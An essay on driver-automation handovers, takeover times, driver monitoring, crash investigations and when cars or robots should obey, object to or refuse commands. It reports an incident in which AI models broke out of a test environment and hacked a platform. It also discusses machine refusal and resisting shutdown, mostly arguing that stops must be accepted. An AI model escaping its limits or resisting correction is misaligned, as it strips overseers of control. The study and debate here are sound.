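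One failure may not lower a driver's trust for long. In another simulator study, *How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025), trust fell immediately after a Level 3 system failed but then recovered fully. This is a problem as cars improve, because drivers will be reminded of a car's limits less often. Nkusi and colleagues recommend warning drivers about possible limits even when the car might have handled the situation.

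### Spoken explanations

Speech can reach a driver who isn't looking at a display, and it can give reasons that a box or a line can't. The voice in Fridman's prototype told the driver when the estimated risk changed. It used the driver's name and adjusted its tone based on what had caught their attention before. A car with a language model could also answer questions such as "Why are we slowing down?"

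But a car at 50 mph travels about 67 metres during a three-second sentence. The drivers on the Volvo test track had only about three seconds after the object reappeared, so an explanation of that length would have ended at about the moment of impact. Speech is better suited to limits that the car can predict, such as roadworks a mile ahead. A short alarm or a force on the wheel makes more sense for sudden dangers. *When2Talk* (2026) studies when an in-car agent should speak.

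A spoken explanation can also mislead the driver even when it accurately describes the car's reasoning. Wang and colleagues point out that research on explanations tends to assume that the car has perceived the road correctly. Suppose a language model bases its explanation on the list of detected objects, and a pedestrian is missing from the list. The car might announce that it is keeping its speed because the road is clear, which would reassure the driver when they may need to brake. A picture of the detected objects at least lets the driver see that the pedestrian is missing.

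### Too much information

Every display competes with the road for the driver's attention. Bloomfield and colleagues advise designers to give drivers neither too much information nor too little. This is reasonable, but designers can't tell from it how much is too much.

In Wang and colleagues' study, drivers who saw both the boxes and the path scored 0.45 points lower on awareness than those who saw only the boxes. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments* describes an earlier study in which showing the car's own planned path increased trust, while showing the predicted paths of other road users increased mental load. Designers might therefore sensibly show less by default and test each addition separately.

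However, giving drivers more information doesn't necessarily mean they watch the road less. In Nkusi and colleagues' study, drivers whose car had announced limits looked at the instruments more than the other group did, but both groups spent about 20% of the time looking away from the road. The extra glances at the instruments seem to have replaced glances elsewhere in the car.

### Trust that the car hasn't earned

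Explanations may also make people trust a car more than they should. Colley (2023) distinguishes overtrust, which exceeds a system's real capabilities, from calibrated trust, which matches them. Wang and colleagues' results look like overtrust. Drivers who saw the planned path trusted the car more than drivers without a display, even though they rated it just after it had failed to respond to a hazard.

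The usual reply is that designers should show the car's weaknesses as well as its plans. This worked with the abstract bars, which reduced trust and made people take control sooner. But lower trust isn't a good goal either, because a driver who distrusts a car completely will keep interrupting it when it is right.

What drivers do is a better test of a display than what they say in questionnaires. A good display should make drivers intervene more often when the car is wrong, without making them intervene more often when it is right. Studies that only stage failures can't measure these unnecessary interventions. Questionnaire answers can also be hard to interpret. *Dissociating certainty and uncertainty for passengers of autonomous vehicles* found that certainty and uncertainty aren't exact opposites for passengers, so an explanation that reduces their uncertainty may not increase their certainty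 by the same amount.

### A car that adapts to its driver

Displays help drivers learn what to expect, but that knowledge can go out of date if the car keeps changing. Fridman's prototype learned from its driver's steering and used what it learned to choose between possible paths. Fridman answers the concern about consistency by saying that driver and car develop a close working relationship through shared experience. A car that drives as its owner does may also be easier for that owner to predict.

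Fridman compares the driver to a horse trainer, who is partly responsible for how the horse behaves. The comparison is a weak guide to the driver's responsibility, because a trainer sets out to teach the horse, whereas a driver may not realise that the car is learning. The manufacturer also decides what the car can learn.

Abbink and colleagues describe a more predictable design with two settings, based on riding a horse with loose or tight reins. With loose reins, the machine does most of the steering. If the driver pushes firmly for long enough, the system switches to tight reins, and the driver does most of the steering. The driver starts this change and can feel it happen.

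Automatic adaptation can work in a similar way if it follows the driver's actions closely. *Effect of Adaptive and Fixed Shared Steering Control on Distracted Driver Behavior* also tested guidance that varied with muscle activity in the driver's forearm. This adaptive guidance reduced workload and the risk of leaving the lane compared with both fixed guidance and manual driving. Drivers could feel these adjustments as they happened, but they couldn't feel a car gradually changing its following distance over several months in the same way.

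Bloomfield and colleagues warn that people who switch between cars may fall back on old habits and leave a task to a car that can't do it. Designers could limit this risk by keeping the car's warnings, its responses to danger and the force needed to overrule it the same for everyone, even if its voice and driving style adapt.

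## Checking that the driver can take control back

A display can warn a driver that the automation is about to stop, but the driver may still be unfit to drive. Narayanan's hand-back rule failed on this point because it could return control to someone who was still asleep. A car that shares the driving therefore has to check the driver before and during a hand-back, and it needs a plan for when the check fails.

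### Hand-back step by step

Suppose a Level 3 car is travelling at 110 km/h (about 68 mph) on a motorway while its driver reads a tablet. The car's map shows roadworks ahead that the automation can't handle.

1. The car works out where its competence ends and how soon it will get there.
2. It estimates the driver's state. The driver's eyes are down and both hands are on the tablet, so it expects a slow response and asks early.
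3. It issues a takeover request, using sound or vibration as well as a symbol that a reader might not see.
4. It keeps driving until it has evidence that the driver is in control.
5. If nobody responds, it stops, preferably somewhere safe.

*The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* describes a slow version of this sequence, in a simulator where drivers could sleep in a seat reclined to 45 degrees. The seat came upright and a voice announced that the automation would switch off in 30 seconds. A tone sounded every five seconds, then continuously for the last five. After 30 seconds the car stopped.

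The fourth step is easy to do badly. In *Highly automated driving*, another simulator study, drivers had eight seconds to regain control by pressing a pedal, turning the wheel or pushing a button. Any of these actions shows that someone is there, but not that they are ready to drive, so a startled driver who stamps on the accelerator would pass. A stricter check could require hands on the wheel, eyes on the road and a few seconds of steady steering, while the car gradually reduces its own steering force. But this would lengthen the period in which the driver and the car might steer against each other.

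### What the car can measure

Fridman wanted cars to sense the driver as rigorously as they sense the road. The signals used to monitor the driver provide different information, and none captures everything.

| Signal | How the car measures it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Gaze | A camera estimates which region the driver is looking at, such as the road or a phone | A driver who looks at the road while thinking about something else |
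| Head position | A camera tracks which way the head points | Eyes that look down while the head faces forward |
| Hands and feet | Sensors in the wheel and pedals, or a camera | A sleeping driver whose hand rests on the wheel |
| Drowsiness | Blink rate, eye movements and body movements | A driver who is worn out but not yet sleepy |
| Mental load | Eye movements or a heart-rate tracker | Changes hidden by movement and electrical noise |

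A cheaper method is to infer drowsiness from the driver's steering corrections, but this doesn't work while the car is steering itself, when detecting drowsiness matters most.

In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) reviewed 100 articles on hand-backs and compared how well the signals predict how long a driver will take to regain control. They rate steering and pedal sensors as widely validated and heart-rate trackers as promising extras. Their rating of gaze is unclear, because they call it ready for use in the text but only "emerging" in their table. Cameras also work less well in poor light or when something blocks the view of the face.

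### Turning readings into a judgement

The simplest check is a time limit on looking away from the road. Merat, Jamson and colleagues tested one in *Transition to manual* (2014), with 37 drivers in a simulator at 70 mph. In one drive, the automation switched off whenever the driver looked away from the centre of the road for ten seconds. In another, it switched off every six minutes, wherever the driver was looking.

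With the limit in place, about half of the drivers learned to keep their eyes forward by the third time the automation switched off. But drivers steered less steadily when it switched off because they were inattentive than when it switched off on schedule, and their gaze wandered for up to 40 seconds afterwards. The rule made drivers take over when they were least prepared. If a driver is inattentive, the car should sound an alert or slow down rather than stop steering.

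A more ambitious approach is to predict this driver's takeover time, the established term for how long a driver takes to resume control after the car requests it. Liang and colleagues define the time budget, or how much warning the car gives before it reaches its limit, as the predicted takeover time plus a buffer.

The model in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) could supply the prediction. It gives an average take-over time of 2.15 seconds for an urgent request with a sound when the driver is looking at a fixed screen and no traffic is nearby. Holding a device multiplies this by about 1.26, and having to consider other traffic multiplies it by about 1.20. A car that detects both would predict 2.15 × 1.26 × 1.20, or about 3.25 seconds. Liang and colleagues found that the budgets recommended in earlier experiments left a buffer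 of about 6 seconds on average. Adding that buffer would give this driver a little over 9 seconds.

This prediction is for an average driver in that situation. A car can't assume that its driver is average, so it would have to learn from past hand-backs or plan for someone much slower.

### False alarms and misses

Any threshold for "not ready" will miss some inattentive drivers and flag some attentive ones. Suppose a car checks its driver 1,000 times and the driver is inattentive in 50 of those checks. The detection rates below are invented for illustration.

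| Setting | Inattention caught | Inattention missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive (catches 98%, wrongly flags 14%) | 49 | 1 | 133 | 27% |
| Tolerant (catches 80%, wrongly flags 2%) | 40 | 10 | 19 | 68% |

The sensitive setting misses almost nothing, but nearly three in four of its alarms are false because the driver is usually attentive. Drivers who hear that many false alarms may ignore a real one or look for a way to defeat the monitor. But a miss can matter far more when a lorry has stopped ahead.

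The right threshold depends on what the car does next. A soft chime barely disturbs the driver, so it can come early, while a stop on a motorway needs much stronger evidence. A car can use both thresholds and strengthen its alerts between them.

Takeover requests can come too early. Liang and colleagues cite evidence that drivers can mistake a very early request for a false alarm, which is dangerous if they then ignore it. They conclude that results improve when drivers have more time than they need to take over, but worsen again when that time becomes needlessly long.

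### How quickly drivers respond

Zhang and colleagues' model comes from a meta-analysis of 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across experimental conditions, with an overall average of 2.72 seconds. Comparing conditions within the same study shows what makes drivers slower or faster.

| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
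| More time available | 1.35 s slower |
| Holding a device | 1.33 s slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand* | 1.19 s slower |
| Other traffic nearby* | 0.49 s slower |
| Looking at something without holding it | 0.29 s slower |
| Any takeover request, compared with none | 0.58 s faster |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | 1.00 s faster |
| Sound or vibration, compared with a visual signal alone* | 1.41 s faster |

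*Based on five or fewer studies.

Putting down a tablet and reaching for the wheel seems to take longer than understanding the alert. Age had no consistent effect on response time. Drivers also respond more slowly when they are given more time, perhaps because they check the mirrors and adjust their seat first, so a slow response doesn't always mean the driver is unready.

The average of 2.72 seconds is a poor basis for design. It excludes drivers who never responded. Most of the studies tested the same people repeatedly, whereas real drivers may get their first takeover request after months of uneventful driving. Only five of the studies used a real car. Zhang and colleagues say their analysis can't establish a safe time budget, because crashes come from the slowest responses rather than the average one.

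*'Takeover time' in driverless cars crucial to safety* (University of Southampton, 2017) reports an experiment by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton in which drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control when nothing was urgent. They advised designers to plan for that whole range.

In another meta-analysis, *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, urgent requests were associated with longer takeover times and heavy traffic with shorter ones. Zhang and colleagues found the opposite for both in their larger analysis. The averages evidently depend a good deal on which experiments are included.

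Recent experiments control the driver's distraction carefully but still keep the period of automated driving short. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), each participant took over nine times at 100 km/h while doing a memory task, with seven seconds' warning of a collision ahead. Each request to take over came 30 to 60 seconds after the automation started. This tests distracted drivers reasonably well, but it doesn't measure the effect of an hour of monotony.

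### Touching the controls and driving well

Researchers often treat a takeover as complete when the driver turns the wheel by more than 2 degrees or presses the brake pedal more than 10% of the way down. A driver can do either without knowing what is in the next lane.

Merat and colleagues kept measuring for a minute after the automation switched off. Drivers made few steering corrections for about ten seconds, then a great many, and their steering settled only after 35 to 40 seconds. That is much longer than the two or three seconds it takes to touch the controls, and at 70 mph a car covers about 1.25 km in 40 seconds. The study had no fully manual drive for comparison, so some of the early unsteadiness may have other causes.

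Drivers can also respond quickly but badly. In the analysis of 51 studies, shorter takeover times were associated with harder braking and swerving, more wandering within the lane and somewhat more crashes. This doesn't show that reacting quickly causes crashes, since drivers react fastest when a crash is already close. But a designer who only tries to shorten takeover times may encourage drivers to panic.

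How quickly drivers take over and how well they do it seem to depend on different abilities. In the simulator experiment in *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025), drivers who were more aware of the situation responded sooner, while those with more spare mental capacity took over better. A monitor that checks only where the driver is looking might therefore predict fairly well when the driver will first move the wheel, but predict little about how well they will drive after that.

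### The distance budget

Seconds matter because the car is moving. At 110 km/h it covers 30.6 metres per second, which is about 122 metres in 4 seconds and 306 metres in 10. If something is blocking the lane, the driver also needs room to stop. The distance required is:

D = vt + v² / 2b

Here v is the car's speed, t is the takeover time and b is the braking rate. With firm but not emergency braking of 4 m/s², stopping from 110 km/h takes about 117 metres.

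| Takeover time | Distance before the driver acts | Distance including braking |
|---|---|---|
| 2.72 s (average in the meta-analysis) | 83 m | 200 m |
| 4 s | 122 m | 239 m |
| 10 s | 306 m | 422 m |
| 25.7 s (slowest in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment) | 785 m | 902 m |

Many experiments give drivers seven seconds, which is 214 metres at this speed. Braking takes 117 metres of that, leaving 97 metres, so the driver has to act within 3.2 seconds. That is enough for the average driver but not for many others, unless they brake harder or steer into a free lane.

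The car can give this much warning only if it detects the problem far enough ahead. A map can show the end of a motorway from kilometres away. Stopped vehicles are much harder to detect early, as Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found when they tested two Level 2 cars on a track for *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*.

Neither car issued a takeover request, though both sometimes gave warnings. For the obstacles they recognised, the warnings came an average of 3.8 seconds ahead in one car and 3.0 seconds in the other. At 100 km/h, the better car warned of a stationary vehicle with a pedestrian beside it from about 100 metres, half the distance the average driver would need at 110 km/h. Both cars missed an overturned vehicle, a traffic cone and a cardboard box at 60 km/h. A car may detect an obstacle before it warns the driver, so its sensors might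 reach further than the distance at which it warns.

Steering failures left even less time. When the cars drifted out of their lane on a bend, the warning came about 0.5 to 0.8 seconds before they crossed the line, and the lane-keeping functions switched off at the same moment.

Li and colleagues use these tests to derive a minimum warning of 4.12 seconds for obstacles. They add the 2.72-second average from the meta-analysis to 1.40 seconds, the time left before a collision when their test drivers took over from a car that hadn't reacted. The total is too short to be a safe minimum because many drivers are slower than average, and the 1.40 seconds came from two experienced drivers who knew what was coming.

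The car can shorten its total stopping distance by slowing down as soon as it issues the request. If it brakes at 2 m/s² during a 4-second takeover, and the driver then brakes at 4 m/s², the total falls from 239 to 170 metres. Zhang and colleagues recommend longer-range sensors and radio links between vehicles, which would let a stopped car signal its presence from beyond a bend.

### What crash investigators found

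In 2024, Ford Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles at highway speeds in two crashes, one in San Antonio and one in Philadelphia. The crashes killed three people in total. BlueCruise steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road with hands off the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes but can't issue regulations, reported on both in March 2026.

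The NTSB (2026) concluded that the drivers' overreliance on the system contributed to both crashes. It also found that alcohol had impaired the driver in the Philadelphia crash. A car ahead of the Ford had just swerved around the stopped vehicles, much as the lead vehicle did in the Volvo track test.

Driver monitoring was running in both cars. Particle.news' *NTSB Sets March 31 Hearing on Ford BlueCruise Fatal Crashes*, an aggregator's summary of the investigators' files, says that the San Antonio driver looked at the centre screen for most of the last five seconds and received two alerts to look forward. In Philadelphia the monitor recorded the driver's eyes as on the road, although a photo from two seconds before the impact appears to show a phone. If it does, the monitor failed to detect the distraction in Philadelphia, whereas in San Antonio it detected the distraction but its alerts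 didn't work.

Neither car braked automatically before the impact, according to WardsAuto. The investigators also criticised features of BlueCruise unrelated to the drivers' state. Particle.news' *NTSB Faults Driver Overreliance and Ford BlueCruise Lapses* reports that the system let drivers switch off automatic emergency braking and travel up to 20 mph above the speed limit. Braking distance rises with the square of speed, so a car travelling that fast needs much more distance to stop.

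The board asked for standard performance requirements and closer federal oversight, and sent its recommendations to the Transportation Secretary in April (NTSB, 2026). BlueCruise remains in wide use, and Dnistran's *Ford’s BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles* reports that its drivers had covered a billion hands-free miles by the autumn of 2026. We can't tell from that figure how safe the system is without a full count of its crashes and a comparison with similar roads.

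Investigations by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which can order recalls, concern similar failures:

- **Tesla.** In 2026 NHTSA upgraded an investigation that could lead to a recall of 3.2 million cars. It began with crashes in which Tesla's self-driving feature failed to alert drivers in fog and other poor visibility, according to Condon (2026), in *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash*.
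- **openpilot.** In September 2026 the agency opened an investigation into this driver-assistance software from comma.ai after five crashes into stopped vehicles. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*, puts the number of injured at 11.

An open investigation isn't a finding against the maker, as the crash in Condon's headline illustrates. A Tesla hit a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a woman inside. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on, but investigators found that the driver had overridden it by pressing the accelerator to full speed. They may never learn whether the driver meant to take control, but the car treated pressing the pedal as a decision to do so. This is again the fourth step of a hand-back, except that here the driver started it.

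### Does the principle ask the impossible?

Decades of research on automation suggest that many people can't stay ready to take over, at least not for long, yet a principle that requires the driver to stay ready assumes they can. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review for the US Air Force, advises designers to expect that "human monitoring of AI systems will be poor". People are most likely to miss events that are rare, unexpected and inconspicuous, and a stopped car in a motorway lane is usually both rare and unexpected.

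The review describes an "automation conundrum", in which people become less likely to notice a problem and take over as the automation becomes more reliable. If a car fails once in five years rather than once an hour, its driver will probably have stopped expecting a failure by the time one happens. If the law then holds that driver responsible, it requires a response that the design has made unlikely.

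The objection is strongest at Level 2, where the driver must notice a failure without any alert. Most drivers in the Volvo test avoided the obstacle, but no maker would accept a brake that failed in an emergency as often as those drivers did.

Better monitoring would require the least change to the car, and it can catch a driver who is texting or falling asleep. It does much less for drivers like those in the Volvo test who crashed while looking at the object, because a camera can't detect that a driver expects the car to act. Regular periods of manual driving may help. The National Academies cite studies in which such periods kept people more engaged and preserved their skills. Merat and colleagues found that drivers coped better when these periods came on schedule, but doubted that switching the automation off every few minutes was practical. Many drivers would presumably stop using automation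 that did this.

Designers can also restrict when the system works, so that less depends on the driver's readiness. At 60 km/h, a driver who takes ten seconds to respond and then brakes at 4 m/s² needs about 201 metres to stop, compared with 422 at 110 km/h. Designers can also cap the car's speed at the legal limit, keep emergency braking on, and prevent the system from operating in fog. Zhang and colleagues would ban handheld devices wherever a takeover could be urgent. These limits are easier to test than a driver's attention, but they remove the feature from many of the roads where people want it.

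The most complete solution is to remove the driver's duty to take control back. Claims Journal's *NTSB Holding Hearing on Two Fatal Ford Hands-Free Crashes* (2026) mentions Ford's plan for a 2028 system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road. At Level 3 the driver would still have to respond to a takeover request, perhaps after an hour of reading, so only Level 4 removes the duty completely.

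Between the two, a Level 3 car could give long warnings for limits it can foresee and handle sudden hazards by itself. The objection is much weaker against this design, because a driver who is slow to take over causes a stop instead of a crash. The design works only if the car can reach a shoulder or another safe place, which Level 3 doesn't require. If the car instead stops in a live lane, the driver behind faces the same problem and may also be relying on automation that misses stationary vehicles.

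## When the machine should obey, object or refuse

A driver who is awake, attentive and ready to drive can still give the car a bad order. Directability, the operator's power to redirect the machine, doesn't mean the machine should carry out every order. The car can obey, object or refuse. Objecting means stating a problem and then obeying if the driver insists. Refusing means not carrying out the order, however often the driver repeats it.

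Some limits on directability are physical. An order to turn into a side road 15 metres ahead is useless at 50 mph, because the car reaches the junction in about 0.7 seconds. Other limits depend on who gives the order. Murphy and Woods wanted robots to respond to people according to their roles, so a passenger's order may count for less than the owner's. The hardest cases involve people who have no say in the order, such as a cyclist in the next lane, because a driver can accept a risk only for themselves.

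### Five tests before accepting a command

*Sorry, I Can't Do That* (Briggs and Scheutz, 2015) sets out five tests that a command should pass before a robot accepts it. For each test, the table adds an example of a command to a car that would fail it.

| Test | Question | Command that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Does the robot know how to do it? | "Reverse the trailer into the drive," when the car has no software for trailers |
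| Capacity | Is the robot physically able to do it? | "Drive to the coast," with a nearly empty battery |
| Priority and timing | Can the robot do it right now? | "Change lanes," while the car is braking for an obstacle |
| Role and obligation | Does the robot's role oblige it to obey this person? | "Turn round," from a child in the back seat |
| Permissibility | Would it violate a norm? | "Use the pavement," to get past a queue |

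Most robots that could turn down an order at the time could give only the first two kinds of excuse. Briggs and Scheutz concentrated on the last two tests, which they combined in one rule:

obl(α, φ) ∧ ¬per(α, ¬φ) ⇒ goal(α, φ)

Here α is the robot and φ is what the person wants done. The robot adopts φ as a goal if it is obliged to do φ and is not permitted to leave φ undone. Whether it is obliged depends on the person's role. The robot must follow a supervisor's orders, except for certain goals that only an administrator can set. In a car, any adult aboard might be able to change the destination, while only the owner could raise the speed cap. The robot is permitted to leave φ undone if φ could harm a person or the robot itself.

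They demonstrated the rule on a Nao, the same small humanoid that Anderson and Anderson used. The robot sat down and stood up when told to. Then, when it was standing at an edge, a person told it to walk forward. Its sonar found no support ahead, so it declined and gave that as the reason. When the person repeated the order, the robot didn't even begin the action, because it now classed walking forward as unsafe. The person then promised to catch it. The robot treated the promise as an exception to its safety rule and walked when it was next ordered to.

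The person in this exchange gave the robot a new fact rather than overruling it, and the same rule then produced a different answer. This is often the best way to resolve a disagreement, but the robot accepted the person's claim without checking it. A driver who tells the car that the road is clear may be looking at a phone, so the car would have to check the claim against its own sensors, or at least move slowly enough to stop if the claim were false.

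The demonstration shows that the mechanism works in a scene built for it. Briggs and Scheutz wrote by hand the robot's explanations for particular cases, and had not yet tested whether people found its refusals appropriate.

### Which refusals can a user overrule?

*Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) puts the tests in order and adds what should happen after a refusal. The machine checks whether the request is feasible, then whether it is safe, then whether it breaks legal, ethical or social norms, and finally whether it is efficient given the machine's other work. This is a position paper, so nobody has built the system it describes.

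They argue that a machine should always explain a refusal, and that what it should explain depends on why it refused. If the task turned out to be impossible, the machine should report what it tried and what happened. If it refuses on safety grounds, it should provide a safety analysis. If the request breaks a norm, it should state the norm and its purpose. If it has something more important to do, it should explain how its responsibilities rank. The user can then judge whether the machine is right, whether an override is possible, and what liability an override would bring.

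The next table follows their list of refusals that a user may overrule, with examples for a car.

| Reason for refusing | Example | Can the user overrule it? |
|---|---|---|
| Not feasible | Driving on with an empty battery | No |
| Unsafe for the user | Driving alone into a severe storm | Yes |
| Unsafe for the surroundings | Setting off towards a pedestrian | No |
| Unsafe for the machine | Leaving the road at the cost of damage | In an emergency |
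| Unethical, antisocial or illegal | An illegal U-turn on an empty street | Yes |
| Inefficient | A detour that delays the car's next passenger | In an emergency |

Where the answer is "yes", the machine is really objecting rather than refusing.

Running every command through the whole sequence would be slow. Slavkovik and colleagues describe three ways to decide when the machine should consider refusing. Designers can list the relevant commands, situations or people in advance, which is simple but fails in cases they didn't list. They can set triggers, such as a low battery or a command that interrupts another task. Or the machine can examine commands at random and learn which kinds tend to cause trouble.

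In one of their examples, too many night-time accidents trigger the car to stop letting people drive at night. If other people had those accidents, a careful driver would lose the right to drive at night because of them. Refusals based on patterns the car has learned by itself have a different drawback, which is that drivers can't easily predict them.

### Three commands to a car

Suppose a passenger in a driverless taxi needs to get to hospital and orders an illegal U-turn. The manoeuvre is feasible, and if the car's sensors show that nobody is near, it is also safe. The request then fails only at the third step. The car declines and explains that the sign forbids U-turns, but the passenger may insist. Slavkovik and colleagues use this case, and in their version the passenger forces the taxi to turn.

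A passenger who is late for a film could insist on the same U-turn as one going to the hospital, because their table lets a user overrule a refusal based on the law without an emergency. It requires an emergency only when the refusal is based on damage or efficiency. Gerdes would let a car break the traffic code only to avoid a collision, and so would refuse both passengers. It might be better to tell the hospital passenger how much time the U-turn would save. If it saves 40 seconds, the passenger may drop the request, and if it saves ten minutes, the passenger and the car can both take that into account.

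In the second case, the passenger wants to leave the road and cross a field. The car refuses because the field would damage it, though the passenger would be safe. The passenger can overrule this refusal only in an emergency, such as a wildfire that has closed the road. Slavkovik and colleagues ask who has the right to damage the machine. An owner has a much stronger claim than a taxi passenger, so the car needs to identify which of them is giving the order. Damage to the car can also endanger the passenger, who would be left on foot with the fire approaching if the suspension broke halfway across the field.

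The third command is to set off while a pedestrian stands in front of the car. In a similar case from the paper, a blind owner tells a robot guide dog to go at a green light just as a driver runs the red. Going would endanger the owner, who can't see the danger, and anyone else crossing. Slavkovik and colleagues don't allow an override in either case. The pedestrian has no chance to consent to the risk, so the driver can't accept it for them.

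But the car may have mistaken a cardboard cut-out blown off a shopfront for a pedestrian, and a refusal that nobody can overrule would then leave it stuck. The driver and the car disagree here about what is in front of them, not about whether it is acceptable to drive at people. The car could therefore let the driver correct its description of the scene without letting the driver overrule the ban, much as the Nao changed its answer after a person promised to catch it. The car would still need strong evidence, because someone trying to get past the safeguard would also claim "that's not a person".

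### Can a user buy an override with liability?

Slavkovik and colleagues regard machines, even autonomous ones, primarily as tools that extend people's will. They conclude that a person should be able to make a machine break a norm if the person understands that it will do so and accepts liability. The machine also needs to check that the person has the authority to do this. Billings used the same reasoning when he wanted authority and responsibility to stay together.

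It works well for the U-turn on an empty street. But if the same sign stood just before a bend, where the car could see only 60 metres ahead, a vehicle coming round the bend at 50 mph would cover that distance in 2.7 seconds. If the turn took eight seconds, the car would need a clear view of about 180 metres to be sure of finishing before anyone arrived, assuming nobody drives faster than 50 mph.

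Checking safety before legality should prevent this turn, because the request fails the safety check and the user can't overrule a danger to others. But this works only if the safety check accounts for vehicles the car can't see. If the car considers only what it has detected, the road looks empty and the sign is the only remaining objection. The passenger can then accept liability and have the car turn in front of an oncoming van. Traffic rules often exist because of dangers like this, so the car should treat the sign as evidence of a hazard as well as a legal obstacle.

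The passenger's acceptance of liability would do little to protect the van's driver. Liability can determine who pays after a crash, but it makes a crash less likely only if the prospect of paying makes the passenger more careful. A passenger panicking about reaching hospital probably isn't weighing the cost of a lawsuit. The passenger may also be unable to pay, and an agreement with the taxi company can't take away the injured driver's own claims.

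Safety is also a matter of degree, since almost every manoeuvre puts somebody at a little risk. If the car refuses every override that poses any risk to others, the passenger can almost never insist on anything, but if it refuses only when harm is nearly certain, the passenger can endanger other people's lives. As with takeovers, somebody has to choose how much risk to allow.

Harm doesn't have to be physical. In another of the paper's examples, a user orders an assistant to send phishing emails, and it refuses because this would be immoral. Going by the table, the user could overrule that refusal, since "unethical" is one of the grounds a user can override. A driver could likewise order a car to follow a former partner home. The car might break no traffic rule and endanger nobody on the road, but the driver's willingness to accept liability would not protect the former partner.

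Liability is a reasonable condition when the harm falls on the user or the user's property, or when only the law is at stake, but a poor one when other people bear the harm. Extending the ban to every harm to others is difficult because the car has to recognise those harms, and a car that refuses to follow a former partner may also refuse to follow a friend to a party.

### Microsoft's draft code

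The proposals so far concern when a machine may refuse. Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a September 2026 draft for the company's own MAI models, addresses when a machine must never resist. Its clauses on human control cover decisions that a car also has to make, although it wasn't written for cars.

The draft has a single overriding objective, according to Woollacott (2026), in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*, which is that people keep meaningful control over AI. Hennis (2026), in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*, describes the clauses that are meant to achieve this:

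- Models must never resist interruption, override, correction or shutdown.
- They must not hide information from human auditors or obscure the record of what they did.
- Autonomous work has an agreed stopping condition, and a model may not continue or restart past it without new authorisation.
- A model must fail at its task if succeeding would meaningfully violate the code.

The last clause stops a model from treating the rules as obstacles to work around. For example, if a car could get a passenger to the airport in time for a flight only by driving along the pavement, it would arrive late instead. A software agent that can't complete a task can often simply stop, but a car has to reach somewhere safe first because it can't stop in the middle lane of a motorway.

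The clause on restarting would prevent a car from resuming a journey that the passenger had ended, even if the car calculated that the passenger would be glad to arrive. Applied strictly, it would also prevent an empty car from moving a few metres to let an ambulance through, though designers could authorise that movement in advance.

The draft also ranks the sources of instructions, with the code itself first, the policies of "Operators" second and users' preferences third. Operators are the businesses and individuals that build products on Microsoft's models. In a car, the equivalent would be the manufacturer or taxi company, and the driver would rank below them. Web pages, files and other AI systems have no authority by default. A car needs a similar rule for messages it receives by radio, though it must still obey temporary road signs and police officers, whose authority comes from the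 law.

Microsoft isn't using the draft to train its models yet. The company opened it for six weeks of consultation on 14 September and plans a revised version towards the end of the year, to guide models developed from 2027. Hennis points out that Microsoft calls the document a north star rather than a guarantee of how its models perform today. The draft therefore isn't evidence that a model trained on such a code would accept a shutdown.

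### Why a machine should accept a stop

A machine that checks whether a stop command is justified before obeying it relies on its own perception and reasoning, but the person may have given the command because one of those failed. If a car hasn't detected a child behind it, the passenger's shout of "stop!" will look like a mistake. In the off-switch game, the machine defers only while it is unsure enough about what the person wants. A fixed rule to accept the stop command protects the child even when the car is confident and wrong.

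Stopping also tends to be easier to reverse than carrying on. A needless stop in a car park wastes a minute, but the car could kill someone if it wrongly refuses to stop. A fixed rule is also much easier to test than a judgement about when to comply, because a tester can give the command in many situations and check that the car stops.

Software agents have already gone beyond the limits set for them. Hürriyet Daily News' *Microsoft publishes AI code of conduct* (2026) describes a July incident in which OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Microsoft didn't mention that incident, but it cited recent hacking campaigns involving AI agents as a reason not to delay.

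A car's acceptance of a stop command can only be near-unconditional, because stopping takes time and the place matters. From 50 mph, braking at a gentle 2 m/s² takes about 11 seconds and 125 metres. If the passenger presses the stop button on a level crossing, the car should clear the rails first. SAE International allows a Level 4 system to delay for reasons like this. The car can reasonably choose how and where to stop, but it shouldn't be able to refuse or keep extending the delay on its own judgement, because that would make the stop button ineffective.

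A person can remain in control of a car even when its only passenger is an unaccompanied toddler, the apparent counterexample from the off-switch game. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues thought it irresponsible to give the child an off switch, but a parent or a remote employee could have it instead. That person could stop the car at any time, and the toddler couldn't strand themselves at the roadside.

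### Why a machine should sometimes refuse

Briggs, Williams and colleagues (2021) argue that robots able to understand language will inevitably receive commands that violate norms and could harm people, and that these robots must be able to reject such commands. A command like this may be malicious, or it may come from someone who has misunderstood the situation, like the guide dog's owner. Slavkovik and colleagues call a machine that always obeys "not useful, possibly unsafe".

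A car that always obeyed would also be only as safe as the most dangerous person able to command it. This matters more once cars accept spoken orders, because even someone who can't drive could then order the car to drive at a crowd.

Briggs and colleagues argue that how the machine phrases a refusal also matters. If a car says it "can't" turn because the turn is illegal, the passenger may not realise that they can insist. If it says it "won't" turn because its steering has failed, the passenger may waste time arguing.

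Refusing can also be dangerous. If a car refuses to leave a burning street because its map shows the only exit as closed, its passengers may die. In a car with a steering wheel, the driver can drive out by hand, but passengers in a driverless taxi without one can't, so its designers need to be more careful about which refusals they make final.

### Declining an order and resisting a stop

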